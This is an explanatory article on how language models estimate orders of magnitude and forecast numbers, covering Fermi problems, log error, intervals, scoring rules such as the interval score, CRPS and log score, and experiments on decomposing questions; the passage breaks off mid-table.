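# Language models on order-of-magnitude estimation and numerical forecasting

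## Order-of-magnitude estimates, intervals and how a language model produces a number

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. People now ask language models for numbers as well as prose. These include existing figures that the person has not looked up, such as how much concrete the world pours in a year, and forecasts, such as how many cars a firm will sell next quarter.

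The quality of the answers matters because many decisions depend on the size of a quantity as well as on whether something will happen. A health ministry that is sure a flu wave is coming still has to decide how many doses to order, and a council that expects costs to rise still has to put a figure in its budget. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) make the same point about economics and public health in *QuantSightBench*, and add that people already consult models for such judgments.

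### Fermi problems and errors by ratio

In a Fermi problem, one estimates a quantity by rough reasoning from known or guessable parts. The textbook example is how many piano tuners work in Chicago. Few people know, but most can guess the city's population, the share of households with a piano, how often a piano is tuned and how many pianos one tuner tunes in a year. Multiplying and dividing those guesses gives an estimate.

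The name comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who on 16 July 1945 stood about ten miles from Trinity, the first test of a nuclear bomb. The blast wave reached him some 40 seconds after the explosion. As it passed, he dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet, and the moving air carried them about two and a half metres. From this measurement, he estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10 kilotons of TNT.

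Fermi left no account of how he got from metres to tons. *Fermi at Trinity* (Katz, 2021) reconstructs a likely route. The displacement and the thickness of the blast wave (roughly 500 metres) give the peak speed of the air, about 3.4 metres per second. That speed gives the energy in the wave, about 1.5 kilotons. Wartime theory implied that about 15% of the bomb's energy would still be in the wave at that distance, and dividing 1.5 by 0.15 gives a yield of 10 kilotons. Most of the risk of error came from the 15% figure. A machine calculation from the 1940s implied a share of only 1.6%, which would have given an estimate of about 90 kilotons from the same displacement.

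The accepted yield of the Trinity test is 21 kilotons. Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*, obtained 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from thirteen samples of glass the fireball made from desert sand, and proposed that as the new value. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, still call 21 kilotons the established value. Fermi's estimate was therefore low by a factor of 2.1 or 2.5, depending on the yield used, partly because some of the energy left as radiation and never pushed any air. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, puts his error at a factor of 2 and calls that "quite impressive".

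Fermi's error is better expressed as a ratio than as a difference of 11,000 tons. Suppose two other people had guessed one ton and 43 kilotons, when the true value was 21 kilotons. Measured by difference, the one-ton guess is more accurate, because it misses by just under 21 kilotons and the other misses by 22. But 43 kilotons is about double the true value, while one ton is too small by a factor of 21,000.

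A logarithmic scale fixes this because equal ratios take up equal distances on it. (The base-10 logarithm of a number is the exponent that 10 must be raised to in order to give that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3.) In *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists, Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) use the example of a value of 10 that either doubles to 20 or halves to 5. The differences are 10 and 5, but the logarithms of 5, 10 and 20 are 0.70, 1 and 1.30, so both changes cover the same distance, 0.30, on the logarithmic scale.

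The log error of an estimate is the difference between its logarithm and the logarithm of the true value. In base 10, an error of 1 is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The size of Fermi's error was 0.32 if the true yield was 21 kilotons and 0.39 if it was 24.8, so the dispute over the yield barely changes how accurate his estimate looks. This is useful because the "true" answer to a Fermi problem is often an estimate itself.

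Ratios are meaningful only for quantities with a real zero and no negative values. Motulsky and colleagues point out that 200 °C is not twice as hot as 100 °C. A company's profit is also poorly suited to a logarithm, because it can be negative.

### Intervals

Fermi's 10 kilotons is a point estimate, a single number given as a best guess, and it doesn't show how far off he thought he might be. An interval expresses that uncertainty with a lower and an upper bound and a stated probability that the true value lies between them. This probability is the interval's nominal level. Authors use the terms confidence, credible or prediction interval.

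Take an invented town and an invented person who gives a 90% interval for each of ten quantities.

| Quantity | 90% interval | Truth | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 8,000–12,000 | 9,400 | yes |
| Dogs | 1,500–5,000 | 3,100 | yes |
| Dentists | 10–25 | 14 | yes |
| Restaurants | 40–90 | 130 | no |
| Street lights | 2,000–6,000 | 4,500 | yes |
| Schoolchildren | 2,500–4,000 | 3,600 | yes |
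| Bicycles | 5,000–9,000 | 16,000 | no |
| Litres of milk sold a day | 3,000–8,000 | 5,200 | yes |
| Weddings a year | 60–120 | 95 | yes |
| Trees in public parks | 1,000–3,000 | 7,000 | no |

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, here seven out of ten, or 70%. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. At a nominal level of 90%, about nine of the ten intervals should have contained the true value, so these answers look poorly calibrated. They look overconfident, which for intervals means too narrow for the probability the person attached to them.

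Ten intervals are weak evidence, though. A perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. Qin and Andriushchenko asked each model 1,000 questions. If those questions are independent, chance typically shifts coverage by only about one percentage point at that sample size.

Very wide intervals can also inflate coverage. Someone who answered "between 1 and 1 billion" to all ten questions would score 100% but give the town no useful information. Intervals should therefore also be judged on sharpness, which is how narrow they are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration.

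One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. Each day an underlying state of the weather takes a value from a bell curve with variance 1, and the day's outcome scatters around that value, also with variance 1. A forecaster who observes the state needs a 90% interval about 3.3 units wide. A forecaster who has only the long-run record must allow for both sources of variation, which add up to a variance of 2, and needs an interval about 4.7 units wide. Both reach 90% coverage in the long run, so only the width of the intervals shows that the first forecaster knows much more about the next day's weather.

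### The lognormal distribution

A probability distribution shows where between an interval's bounds the truth is likely to lie, which the bounds alone do not. For an uncertain positive quantity, the usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This distribution never goes below zero and has a long tail to the right.

Multiplication tends to produce this lopsided shape. Motulsky and colleagues simulated a thousand throws of four dice. The sums were spread symmetrically around the middle, while the products clustered at the low end with a tail to the right. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the lopsidedness largely disappears on a logarithmic scale. The answer to a Fermi problem is usually a product of several uncertain parts, so its uncertainty should be lopsided in the same way.

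Two numbers fix a lognormal. Write *m* for the median, the value that the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, and *a* and *b* for the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval that leaves 5% on each side. The bell curve is symmetric, so on the logarithmic scale the median sits halfway between the bounds:

*m* = √(*a* × *b*)

The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, which gives the spread of the natural logarithm:

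σ = ln(*b*/*a*) / 3.29

Fermi stated no interval, but suppose he had said 2.5 to 40 kilotons. Then the median is √(2.5 × 40) = 10 kilotons and σ is ln(16)/3.29, or 0.84. One standard deviation is a factor of about 2.3, so he would have assigned a probability of about two-thirds to the range from 4.3 to 23 kilotons. The accepted value of 21 kilotons falls just inside that range.

The mean of this distribution is about 14 kilotons, well above the median, because of the long right tail. A "best guess" could mean either one. The mean is better for a budget that has to cover many such items, because the expected total is the sum of the means, which generally differs from the sum of the medians.

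People often supply a median as well as both bounds, *a* and *b*, and the three numbers may not fit a lognormal exactly. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a page of notes for simulation modellers, says a lognormal is probably a fair description if the reported median is close to √(*a* × *b*). The page's code keeps the median and the ratio *b*/*a*, and lets the bounds shift a little. In the estimation tool Guesstimate, the user enters only a range for a lognormal, and the software treats its ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, according to the tool's *input types* documentation.

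The lognormal suits quantities with no ceiling. It is a poor fit for a candidate's share of the vote, which cannot pass 100%.

### Numbers that exist and numbers that do not

Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, asked language models how many standard marbles fill a one-cup measuring cup. They measured this by hand three times and used the median as the correct answer. They also told the models that Ford sold 531,662 vehicles in the second quarter of 2023 and asked how many it sold in the second quarter of 2024.

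Anyone with a cup and a bag of marbles can remove the uncertainty about the marble estimate. But part of the uncertainty about Ford's sales could not be removed in 2023, because the buyers had not yet decided, so even an ideal forecaster would have needed an interval of some width.

Whether a language model is estimating or forecasting depends on its training cutoff, the date up to which its developer collected the text it learned from. The Ford question is a forecast only for a model whose cutoff comes before the outcome. Chuang and colleagues left one model out of these questions because its cutoff was April 2024. For a model with a 2026 cutoff, all of these questions are about the past, and a correct answer may come from memory. Leakage means that information about the answer has reached the model, through its training data or through search results.

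Forecasting questions also differ in the form of the answer. "Will Ford sell more than 500,000 vehicles?" is a binary question, answered with a probability of yes. "How many vehicles will Ford sell?" is a numeric question. Qin and Andriushchenko observe that benchmarks for model forecasting consist mostly of binary and multiple-choice questions, and built theirs from numeric ones, such as how many millions of ounces the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025 (the answer was 117.6).

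A distribution over a quantity gives a probability for every yes-or-no question about whether the quantity exceeds a threshold. Under the invented Fermi distribution above, for instance, the chance of more than 20 kilotons is about 21%. Numeric questions also require a sense of scale that binary ones do not. Someone who knows nothing about silver can answer 50% to a binary question and look merely uninformed, but to give a number they must choose between thousands of ounces and billions.

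### How a language model writes a number

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model therefore writes a number from left to right, one token at a time.

Llama-2-7B, a small and now old model, uses one token per digit. After it has written 5, 3 and 1, the finished number could still be 531 or 531662. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) note in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* that the position of the decimal point and the number of digits, which determine a number's size, are often settled late in the writing.

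Piskorz and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and recorded its internal state, the long list of values it computes before it writes the first digit. They then trained small networks to predict from that state the number the model would write. These networks got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time, and similar ones could predict how widely the model's answers would vary over repeated runs. So the size of the number is largely settled before the first digit appears, at least when the task is to continue a series. The same may not hold for a question asked in words, such as one about the world's concrete.

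Repeated answers to the same question vary because the software normally picks each token at random, weighted by a setting called temperature and the probabilities the model computes. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same each time. At temperature 1, it picks tokens in proportion to their computed probabilities. Chuang and colleagues asked a model each question 30 times at temperature 1, much as one might poll a crowd.

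Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty by prompting it repeatedly and measuring how much its estimates vary, or by asking it for an interval. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) describes a study that uses both methods. The two can disagree, and neither is guaranteed to be calibrated. A model can return the same wrong number thirty times, and it generates the text of an interval by the same process as the estimate.

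The text a model writes before its number also affects the number, since every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Chuang and colleagues ended their questions with the instruction "Think step-by-step", which prompts a model to write out, say, the volume of the cup and the volume of a marble before dividing one by the other. If the model allows for the gaps between marbles in one run but not in another, the final numbers differ. Developers train reasoning models to write out such working without the instruction, often at length.

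Some models can also search for information, which is called retrieval. Qin and Andriushchenko compared three conditions: the question alone, the question with a short background passage, and the question with a search tool. With the tool, a model could query a collection of about 320,000 news articles as often as it needed before giving a 90% interval. Search can let a model look up a number it would otherwise have to estimate, and it may still turn up last year's figure if the current one is missing. It can also leak the answer to a forecasting question. To prevent this, Qin and Andriushchenko took their background articles from January to August 2025 and used only questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026.

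## Scoring an estimate or an interval

Researchers who test language models on numbers use several different scores, and an answer that looks good on one can look bad on another.

### Point estimates

For Fermi problems, a common score takes the log error and turns it into a mark between 0 and 1:

Fermi score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate/truth)| / 3)

Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a test of a recent language model on 557 Fermi problems, uses this formula. An exact answer scores 1, an inexact one loses a third of a point for each factor of ten of error, and an answer wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. Fermi's estimate of 10 kilotons for a 21-kiloton bomb would score 0.89, and a guess of one ton would score 0. If the answer key is wrong by a factor of two, the score changes by at most 0.10, though some keys are wrong by much more.

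A Fermi score somewhat above zero is not evidence of skill, because answering every question in this set with the same number scores 0.22, according to Sentinel. The average also does not show the direction of the errors or how they are spread. A model that is wrong by a factor of ten every time averages 0.67, the same as a model that is exact on two questions out of three and wrong by a factor of a million on the third. The second model would be much more dangerous to use for setting a budget.

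The other common measure is the normalized error, which is the everyday percentage error written as a fraction:

normalized error = |estimate − truth| / truth

Normalized error works well for near misses, but it penalizes large overestimates much more than large underestimates. If the truth is 2,000, an estimate of 20 has a normalized error of 0.99 and an estimate of 200,000 has one of 99, although both are wrong by a factor of 100. For a positive quantity, the error of an underestimate can never exceed 1, while the error of an overestimate has no limit.

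Guessing below the median can therefore lower the expected normalized error, so a model that always guesses low could score better than a more accurate one. In the invented distribution for Fermi's estimate, which has a median of 10 kilotons and a 90% interval from 2.5 to 40, the answer with the lowest expected error is 4.9 kilotons, less than half the median. For a lognormal with median *m* and log standard deviation σ, the best answer is *m* × e^(−σ²), which falls quickly as uncertainty grows.

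The choice of error measure hardly matters when an estimate is close to the truth. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the error in natural logarithms is then almost the same as the percentage error. The log error stays closest to a symmetric percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of the estimate and the truth, even when the estimate is off by a factor of two or three. For an estimate of twice the truth, the log error is 0.69, the symmetric error is 0.67 and the normalized error is 1.

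The score also determines which "best guess" people should report. They should report the median if the score is absolute error and the mean if it is squared error, as Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*. The median is also the right choice for absolute log error, because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is in the middle.

### Intervals and proper scoring rules

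Absurdly wide bounds score best on coverage alone, and reporting the average width alongside coverage is not enough to fix this.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) simulated a series whose next value is harder to predict at some times than at others, and made 100,000 forecasts with each of several methods. One method widened its 95% intervals whenever the series became harder to predict. Another shrank its interval to a single point exactly when uncertainty was greatest. Both had 95% coverage, but the second method's intervals were narrower on average (3.79 units against 4.00), so comparing only coverage and average width would have favored the worse method.

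The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, put them in the right order, at 9.55 for the sensible method and 10.64 for the other (lower is better). It combines width and misses for each question before averaging:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × *d*

Here *l* and *u* are the lower and upper bounds, and *d* is the distance from the truth to the nearer bound if the truth falls outside the interval, or zero if it falls inside. The symbol α stands for the share of intervals that should miss the truth, which is 0.10 at the 90% level. At that level, the score penalizes each unit of *d* as much as 20 units of width.

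The factor of 20 means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the 90% interval they actually believe. Moving the upper bound outward by a small step always adds one step to the penalty for width, and it removes 20 steps from the penalty for missing whenever the truth lies beyond the bound. The move improves the expected score as long as the forecaster thinks the truth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above the bound. It stops helping when exactly 5% of the probability remains above the upper bound, and the same reasoning puts 5% below the lower one.

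Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting something other than their real belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Some plausible-looking rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people and computer programs forecast public questions, gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. If the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% scores 0.80. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54 for the 5% answer.

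However, a single forecaster's total under a proper scoring rule may not reveal that the stated probabilities were badly off, which is a good reason to report coverage alongside the interval score. Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, imagines an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the familiar proper rules, this expert gets the same total for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails. A rival who had said 90% would have scored better on the 100 heads, so the rules still work for comparing forecasters.

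### The interval score on a logarithmic scale

When intervals are scored in raw units, questions about large quantities dominate the average. An interval from 500 to 5,000 has a width of 4,500, while one from 500 million to 5 billion has a width of 4.5 billion, although each spans a factor of ten. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before applying the formula, and call the average the mean log interval score. The score remains proper because the logarithm preserves order, so the logarithm of a quantity's 5th percentile is the 5th percentile of its logarithm.

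Here is the calculation in base-10 logarithms for three 90% intervals when the truth is 2,000.

| Interval | Width | Miss | Charge for the miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.00 | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| 800 to 1,500 | 0.27 | 0.125 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| 1 to 1 billion | 9.00 | none | 0 | 9.00 |

The second interval is much narrower than the first, and the truth lies only a third above its upper bound, yet its score is nearly three times as bad. The absurd interval scores worst of all, even though it contains the truth. Natural logarithms would make every score 2.3 times as large, so comparing scores from different papers requires checking which base each one uses.

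Scores at different nominal levels are not comparable. The penalty for missing by one order of magnitude is 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses both levels on 500 Fermi problems. Its answer key gives only the exponent of the nearest power of ten, such as 13 for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania, so an interval can have zero width and still be right.

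Bosse and colleagues cite an argument against counting every question equally, which is that raw units rightly direct attention to the largest outbreaks, where public health has most at stake. In their 2023 paper, they scored European COVID-19 forecasts in raw units and on a logarithmic scale, and the ranking of the forecasting models changed. The logarithmic scale penalized models relatively more for missing the start of a rise and less for missing the decline after a peak. They recommend using the logarithmic score alongside the raw one. They had to add 1 to every count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm and an interval with a lower bound of zero would otherwise be infinitely wide.

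### Scoring a whole distribution

When a forecaster gives a full distribution, the judge can use all of it. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ truth})² d*x*

For any threshold *x*, the forecast implies a probability *F*(*x*) that the quantity is no larger than *x*. Once the quantity is known, the right answer is 1 if it is no larger than *x* and 0 otherwise. The CRPS squares the difference between *F*(*x*) and that answer, then integrates over all thresholds, so it scores a numeric forecast as a yes-or-no forecast at every threshold.

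Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 1,000 and 3,000, and the truth is 2,000. For every threshold between 1,000 and 3,000, the forecast probability of falling below it is one half, while the outcome is either 0 or 1, so the squared gap is 0.25. Over a range of 2,000, this adds up to a CRPS of 500. The CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, so an estimate of 1,000 would score 1,000. A judge can therefore compare people who give distributions with people who give only a number.

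Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent formula in which the CRPS is the average distance between random draws from the forecast and the truth, minus half the average distance between two draws. This suits language models because the CRPS can be estimated directly from, say, thirty answers a model gives to the same question. If the forecaster gives intervals at several levels instead, a weighted average of their interval scores approximates the CRPS, and the approximation improves as the number of evenly spaced levels grows.

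The CRPS is in the units of the quantity, so it has the same problem with large numbers as the raw interval score. One solution is to take logarithms first. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), which uses 178 statistics on health, company finance and pay, instead divides the model's CRPS by that of a simple statistical estimate from five randomly drawn records. A ratio below 1 means the model did better than that estimate. This is easy to interpret, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing a score with a reference forecast's in this way generally makes it improper. For yes-or-no forecasts, at least, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows.

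### The logarithmic score and "porcupine" forecasts

Metaculus asks for a whole distribution on its numeric questions and scores it by its height at the true value:

log score = ln(*p*(truth))

Here *p* is the probability density, the height of the forecaster's curve, in units where a flat curve over the question's whole range has a height of about 1. Higher is better. (Many statisticians put a minus sign in front, as in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), so that lower is better.)

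The log score and the CRPS are both strictly proper, but the log score depends only on the curve's height at the outcome. In an example from the 2022 software guide by Bosse and colleagues, two forecasters each give a 35% chance to two goals in a football match, and two goals is the result. One centres the forecast on two, while the other gives substantial probability to results far from two. They get the same log score, but the second forecaster gets a worse CRPS.

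The log score also penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the CRPS. A forecast that gave the truth no probability gets a log score of minus infinity, but its CRPS stays finite. Metaculus prefers log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast "consequential tail events", where the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance matters. To keep the scores manageable, the site adds a flat layer of height 0.01 to every curve and limits the height to about 35. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range. Metaculus acknowledges in its report on an early 2026 tournament that bots are therefore not penalized for their worst numeric forecasts.

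In head-to-head comparisons, the site multiplies the difference between the two forecasters' log scores by 100. A forecaster who assigns twice as much probability density to the true value as a rival does leads by 69 points on that question.

This let a bot gain points without forecasting any better. Suppose a question is about the number of hurricanes in a season, with a range of 0 to 20. A person draws a smooth curve over that range. A bot gives each whole number the same probability as the person does, but concentrates it in a spike a quarter of a unit wide and puts none between the spikes. The bot's curve is then about four times as high at every value that can occur, so it gains about 139 points whatever the outcome. By comparison, professional forecasters led the best bots by an average of about 20 points a question in the spring of 2025.

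Metaculus reports that some bot makers did this in the 2026 tournament, and calls the results "porcupine" distributions because of their many spikes. The trick mostly favoured bots, because they can submit these curves through the site's programming interface, while people have to click carefully on a screen.

To fix this, the site converts affected questions to a discrete type, which scores the probability of each possible value instead of the height of a curve, so forecasters gain nothing by squeezing the probability into a spike. The discrete type is meant for questions with up to about 200 outcomes. One converted question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month and had 152 outcomes: each whole number from 0 to 150, plus "more than 150".

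Gneiting and Raftery describe the same problem in a 2005 prediction contest and give two solutions. A judge can restrict outcomes to the values that can occur, as Metaculus now does, or switch to a score such as the CRPS. Narrow spikes barely change the CRPS because it depends on how much probability lies below each threshold.

### When the scores disagree

Suppose the truth is again 2,000 and two forecasters give lognormal distributions. Ana's median is 1,000, with a 90% interval from 400 to 2,500. Ben's median is 2,000, with a 90% interval from 500 to 8,000. The table shows both forecasters' scores in base-10 logarithms.

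| | Ana | Ben | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score (lower is better) | 0.80 | 1.20 | Ana |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.27 | 0.09 | Ben |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.09 | Ben |

Both intervals contain the truth, so the interval score depends only on width, and Ana's narrower interval scores better. The truth is near the edge of Ana's interval and in the exact middle of Ben's, which affects the other two scores but not this one. Neither ranking is wrong, because someone who will use only the two bounds has reason to prefer Ana's interval, while someone who needs a central figure has reason to prefer Ben's.

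The log score in the table assumes that both distributions are lognormal. A few percentiles don't determine the shape of the tails, so they are not enough to calculate a log score, as *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) points out. A judge who asks models only for intervals has to use an interval score or assume a shape for the distribution.

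Scoring rules can also disagree over thousands of forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of air pressure at sea level, each with forecasts from five runs of a weather model, and used the spread of the five as the forecast's standard deviation. This spread was too small, since the typical error was 1.55 times larger. They then multiplied the spread by different factors to see which gave the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score, presumably because the log score penalizes rare large misses heavily, and extra width reduces that penalty while worsening the other scores only slightly. Both rules are proper, which guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score but does not determine how to rank imperfect forecasts. They also tried an improper rule, which scores a forecast by the height of its density curve at the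 observed pressure. Its best factor was 0.05, which would have made forecasts that were already too narrow twenty times narrower.

### How many questions a coverage figure needs

If the questions are independent, the standard error of coverage, which is the typical size of the deviation due to chance, is

standard error = √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*)

where *c* is the nominal level and *n* the number of questions. The last column below shows where a calibrated forecaster's coverage should fall about 95% of the time, using a bell-curve approximation that is rough for 30 questions.

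| Questions | Standard error at 90% | Range due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.5 points | 79% to 100% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 84% to 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 points | 88% to 92% |

If a model's 90% intervals achieve 80% coverage on 30 questions, that is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time. On 100 questions, the same shortfall is more than three standard errors, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If two models both have coverage near 75% on 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a gap of one or two points between them could easily be due to chance.

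These figures are too optimistic when questions are related. One surprise in the oil market could push petrol prices, inflation and airline profits all outside a model's intervals. Bosse and colleagues warn in their software guide that correlated forecasts can cause false positives in ordinary significance tests, and suggest averaging within related groups, such as all forecasts made on one date, before testing. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for a similar reason. If 1,000 questions come in 100 groups of ten, and the hits and misses within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error at the 90% level is 1.8 points, about the same as for 270 independent questions.

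## Breaking the question into parts

Decomposition replaces one hard quantity with several easier ones that combine to give it. The piano-tuner estimate is a decomposition, and so is Fermi's estimate of a yield in kilotons from the displacement of his paper. Decomposition may not improve an estimate, because each part has its own error and multiplying the parts also multiplies their errors.

### How errors combine

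Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, so the log error of a product is the sum of the log errors of its parts. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. On average their squares add:

combined error = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²)

Each *e* is the root-mean-square log error of one part. Decomposition helps only if the combined error is smaller than that of a direct guess. Suppose the direct guess is typically off by one order of magnitude.

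| Method | Typical log error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct guess | 1.00 | 10 |
| Four independent parts, 0.3 each | 0.60 | 4 |
| Four parts, 0.3 each, correlation 0.5 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Six independent parts, 0.45 each | 1.10 | 13 |

An error of 0.3 in the base-10 logarithm is a factor of two, so splitting the question into four independent parts is better than guessing directly if a person can guess each part to within about a factor of two. An error of 0.45 is a factor of 2.8, and combining six parts with errors of that size gives a worse estimate than the direct guess, even though each part is much easier than the original question.

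Correlation nearly wipes out the gain in the third row. For *n* parts with the same error *e* and a correlation ρ between every pair, the combined error is

*e* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

If a direct guess is off by 1.0, splitting the question into four parts reduces the error only when each part's error is small enough. The limit for each part is 0.50 if the errors are independent, 0.32 if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.25 if they always move together.

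Errors are correlated when one misjudgment affects several parts. Someone who imagines Chicago as richer than it is will probably overestimate both the share of households with a piano and how often the owners have it tuned. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives an example where two parts are each 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high. In a sum, the same two errors would make the total only 20% too high. In a division they would cancel, so a person who overestimates the volumes of both a cup and a marble by 20% still gets the right number of marbles.

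The parts are rarely equally uncertain, and because their errors are squared before being added, the largest error accounts for most of the total. If three parts have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 0.6, the combined error is 0.62. Halving the largest error reduces it to 0.35, while halving one of the small ones leaves it at 0.62. So it makes sense to look for a better figure for the most uncertain part, as Fermi might have done for the share of the energy left in the blast wave, rather than refine the others.

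The formula can also be used to combine intervals for the parts into an interval for the answer, if the uncertainty about each part is roughly lognormal. A part with a typical error of 0.3 has a 90% interval that extends a factor of 3.1 in each direction from the best guess. For the product of four such parts with independent errors, the interval extends a factor of 9.7 in each direction. Multiplying the four lower bounds together and the four upper bounds together gives a factor of 94 in each direction, which is correct only if the four errors are perfectly correlated.

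### Errors in the structure

All of this assumes that the decomposition is correct. If it leaves out a factor, counts something twice or uses the wrong operation, the answer will be wrong even if the figure for every part is exact.

Leaving out a small part of a quantity may add little error to the estimate. One decomposition in an early experiment estimated sales of Polaroid film from the number of families, the share with a Polaroid camera and the film each owner used, but left out businesses. If businesses bought a tenth of the film, the log error from leaving them out would be 0.05, whereas forgetting to multiply a weekly figure by 52 would cause an error of 1.7.

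Double counting can produce far larger errors. In *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse*, Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 how many lives a year would be saved if everyone in the world had to wear a face mask in public. The model reasonably started by multiplying the world's population by a death rate from respiratory disease and by the reduction in risk from masks. But it then multiplied by the world's population again, which gives about 1.3 billion billion lives.

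Another model in the same study had to work out how many drops of water fill an Olympic swimming pool. It had the correct volumes from the question's fact sheet but multiplied them instead of dividing. Multiplying by a number instead of dividing by it makes the answer wrong by a factor of that number squared. Because the volume of a drop in cubic metres is so small, the error was more than 17 orders of magnitude.

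Asking more people doesn't correct such a mistake if they all use the same faulty structure. A better check is to estimate the quantity by a different route, as MacGregor recommends in a 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*. If two independent routes each have a typical error of 0.6 orders of magnitude, their answers should typically differ by about 0.85, so a gap of two or three suggests that at least one route has a faulty structure.

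### Experiments with people

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton business school to estimate quantities in the United States. About half, chosen at random, answered directly. The others answered a version that the experimenters had split into parts. For the amount of tobacco the country produced in 1969, for example, they estimated the population, the share of people who smoked, how many cigarettes a smoker smoked per day, how many cigarettes a pound of tobacco makes and several similar figures.

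The score was the ratio between the estimate and the true value, with the larger number on top, so a perfect answer scores 1. Three groups of students received somewhat different instructions. Each cell below shows the median ratio for direct answers, then for the split version.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | not asked | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
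| Polaroid colour film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards in a contest | not asked | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting the question into parts gave significantly better answers in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse answers in only one. It also prevented many of the worst errors. Of the direct answers about tobacco, 64% were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts.

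Splitting the postcard question into parts still left the typical student wrong by a factor of more than 100. A radio station and a chewing-gum company had promised a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most handwritten cards, and 66.5 million cards arrived. The city's population is easy enough to estimate, but the decomposition leaves the hard part, how many cards a teenager will write to win a concert, as a single guess. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that a misprint in the 1975 article turned 66.5 million into 66.5 billion, and that other papers repeated the error.

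MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988 with 16 problems, such as the value of imported cars sold in the country in a year. MacGregor and Armstrong later sorted these problems by the size of the true number and how much people disagreed about it. On six problems with large numbers and wide disagreement, decomposition cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. On five with smaller numbers and close agreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. These ratios compare the truth with a group's average answer, so a ratio of 99 means the whole group was badly wrong about the scale, and adding more guessers would not have fixed the error.

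Sorting old results makes it easy to find a pattern, so MacGregor and Armstrong tested the idea on ten new problems. They recruited 280 people through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to answer directly or in parts. The table shows the typical error ratios. The last column is the direct ratio divided by the decomposed ratio, so a number above 1 means that decomposition helped.

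| Quantity | True value | Direct | In parts | Gain |
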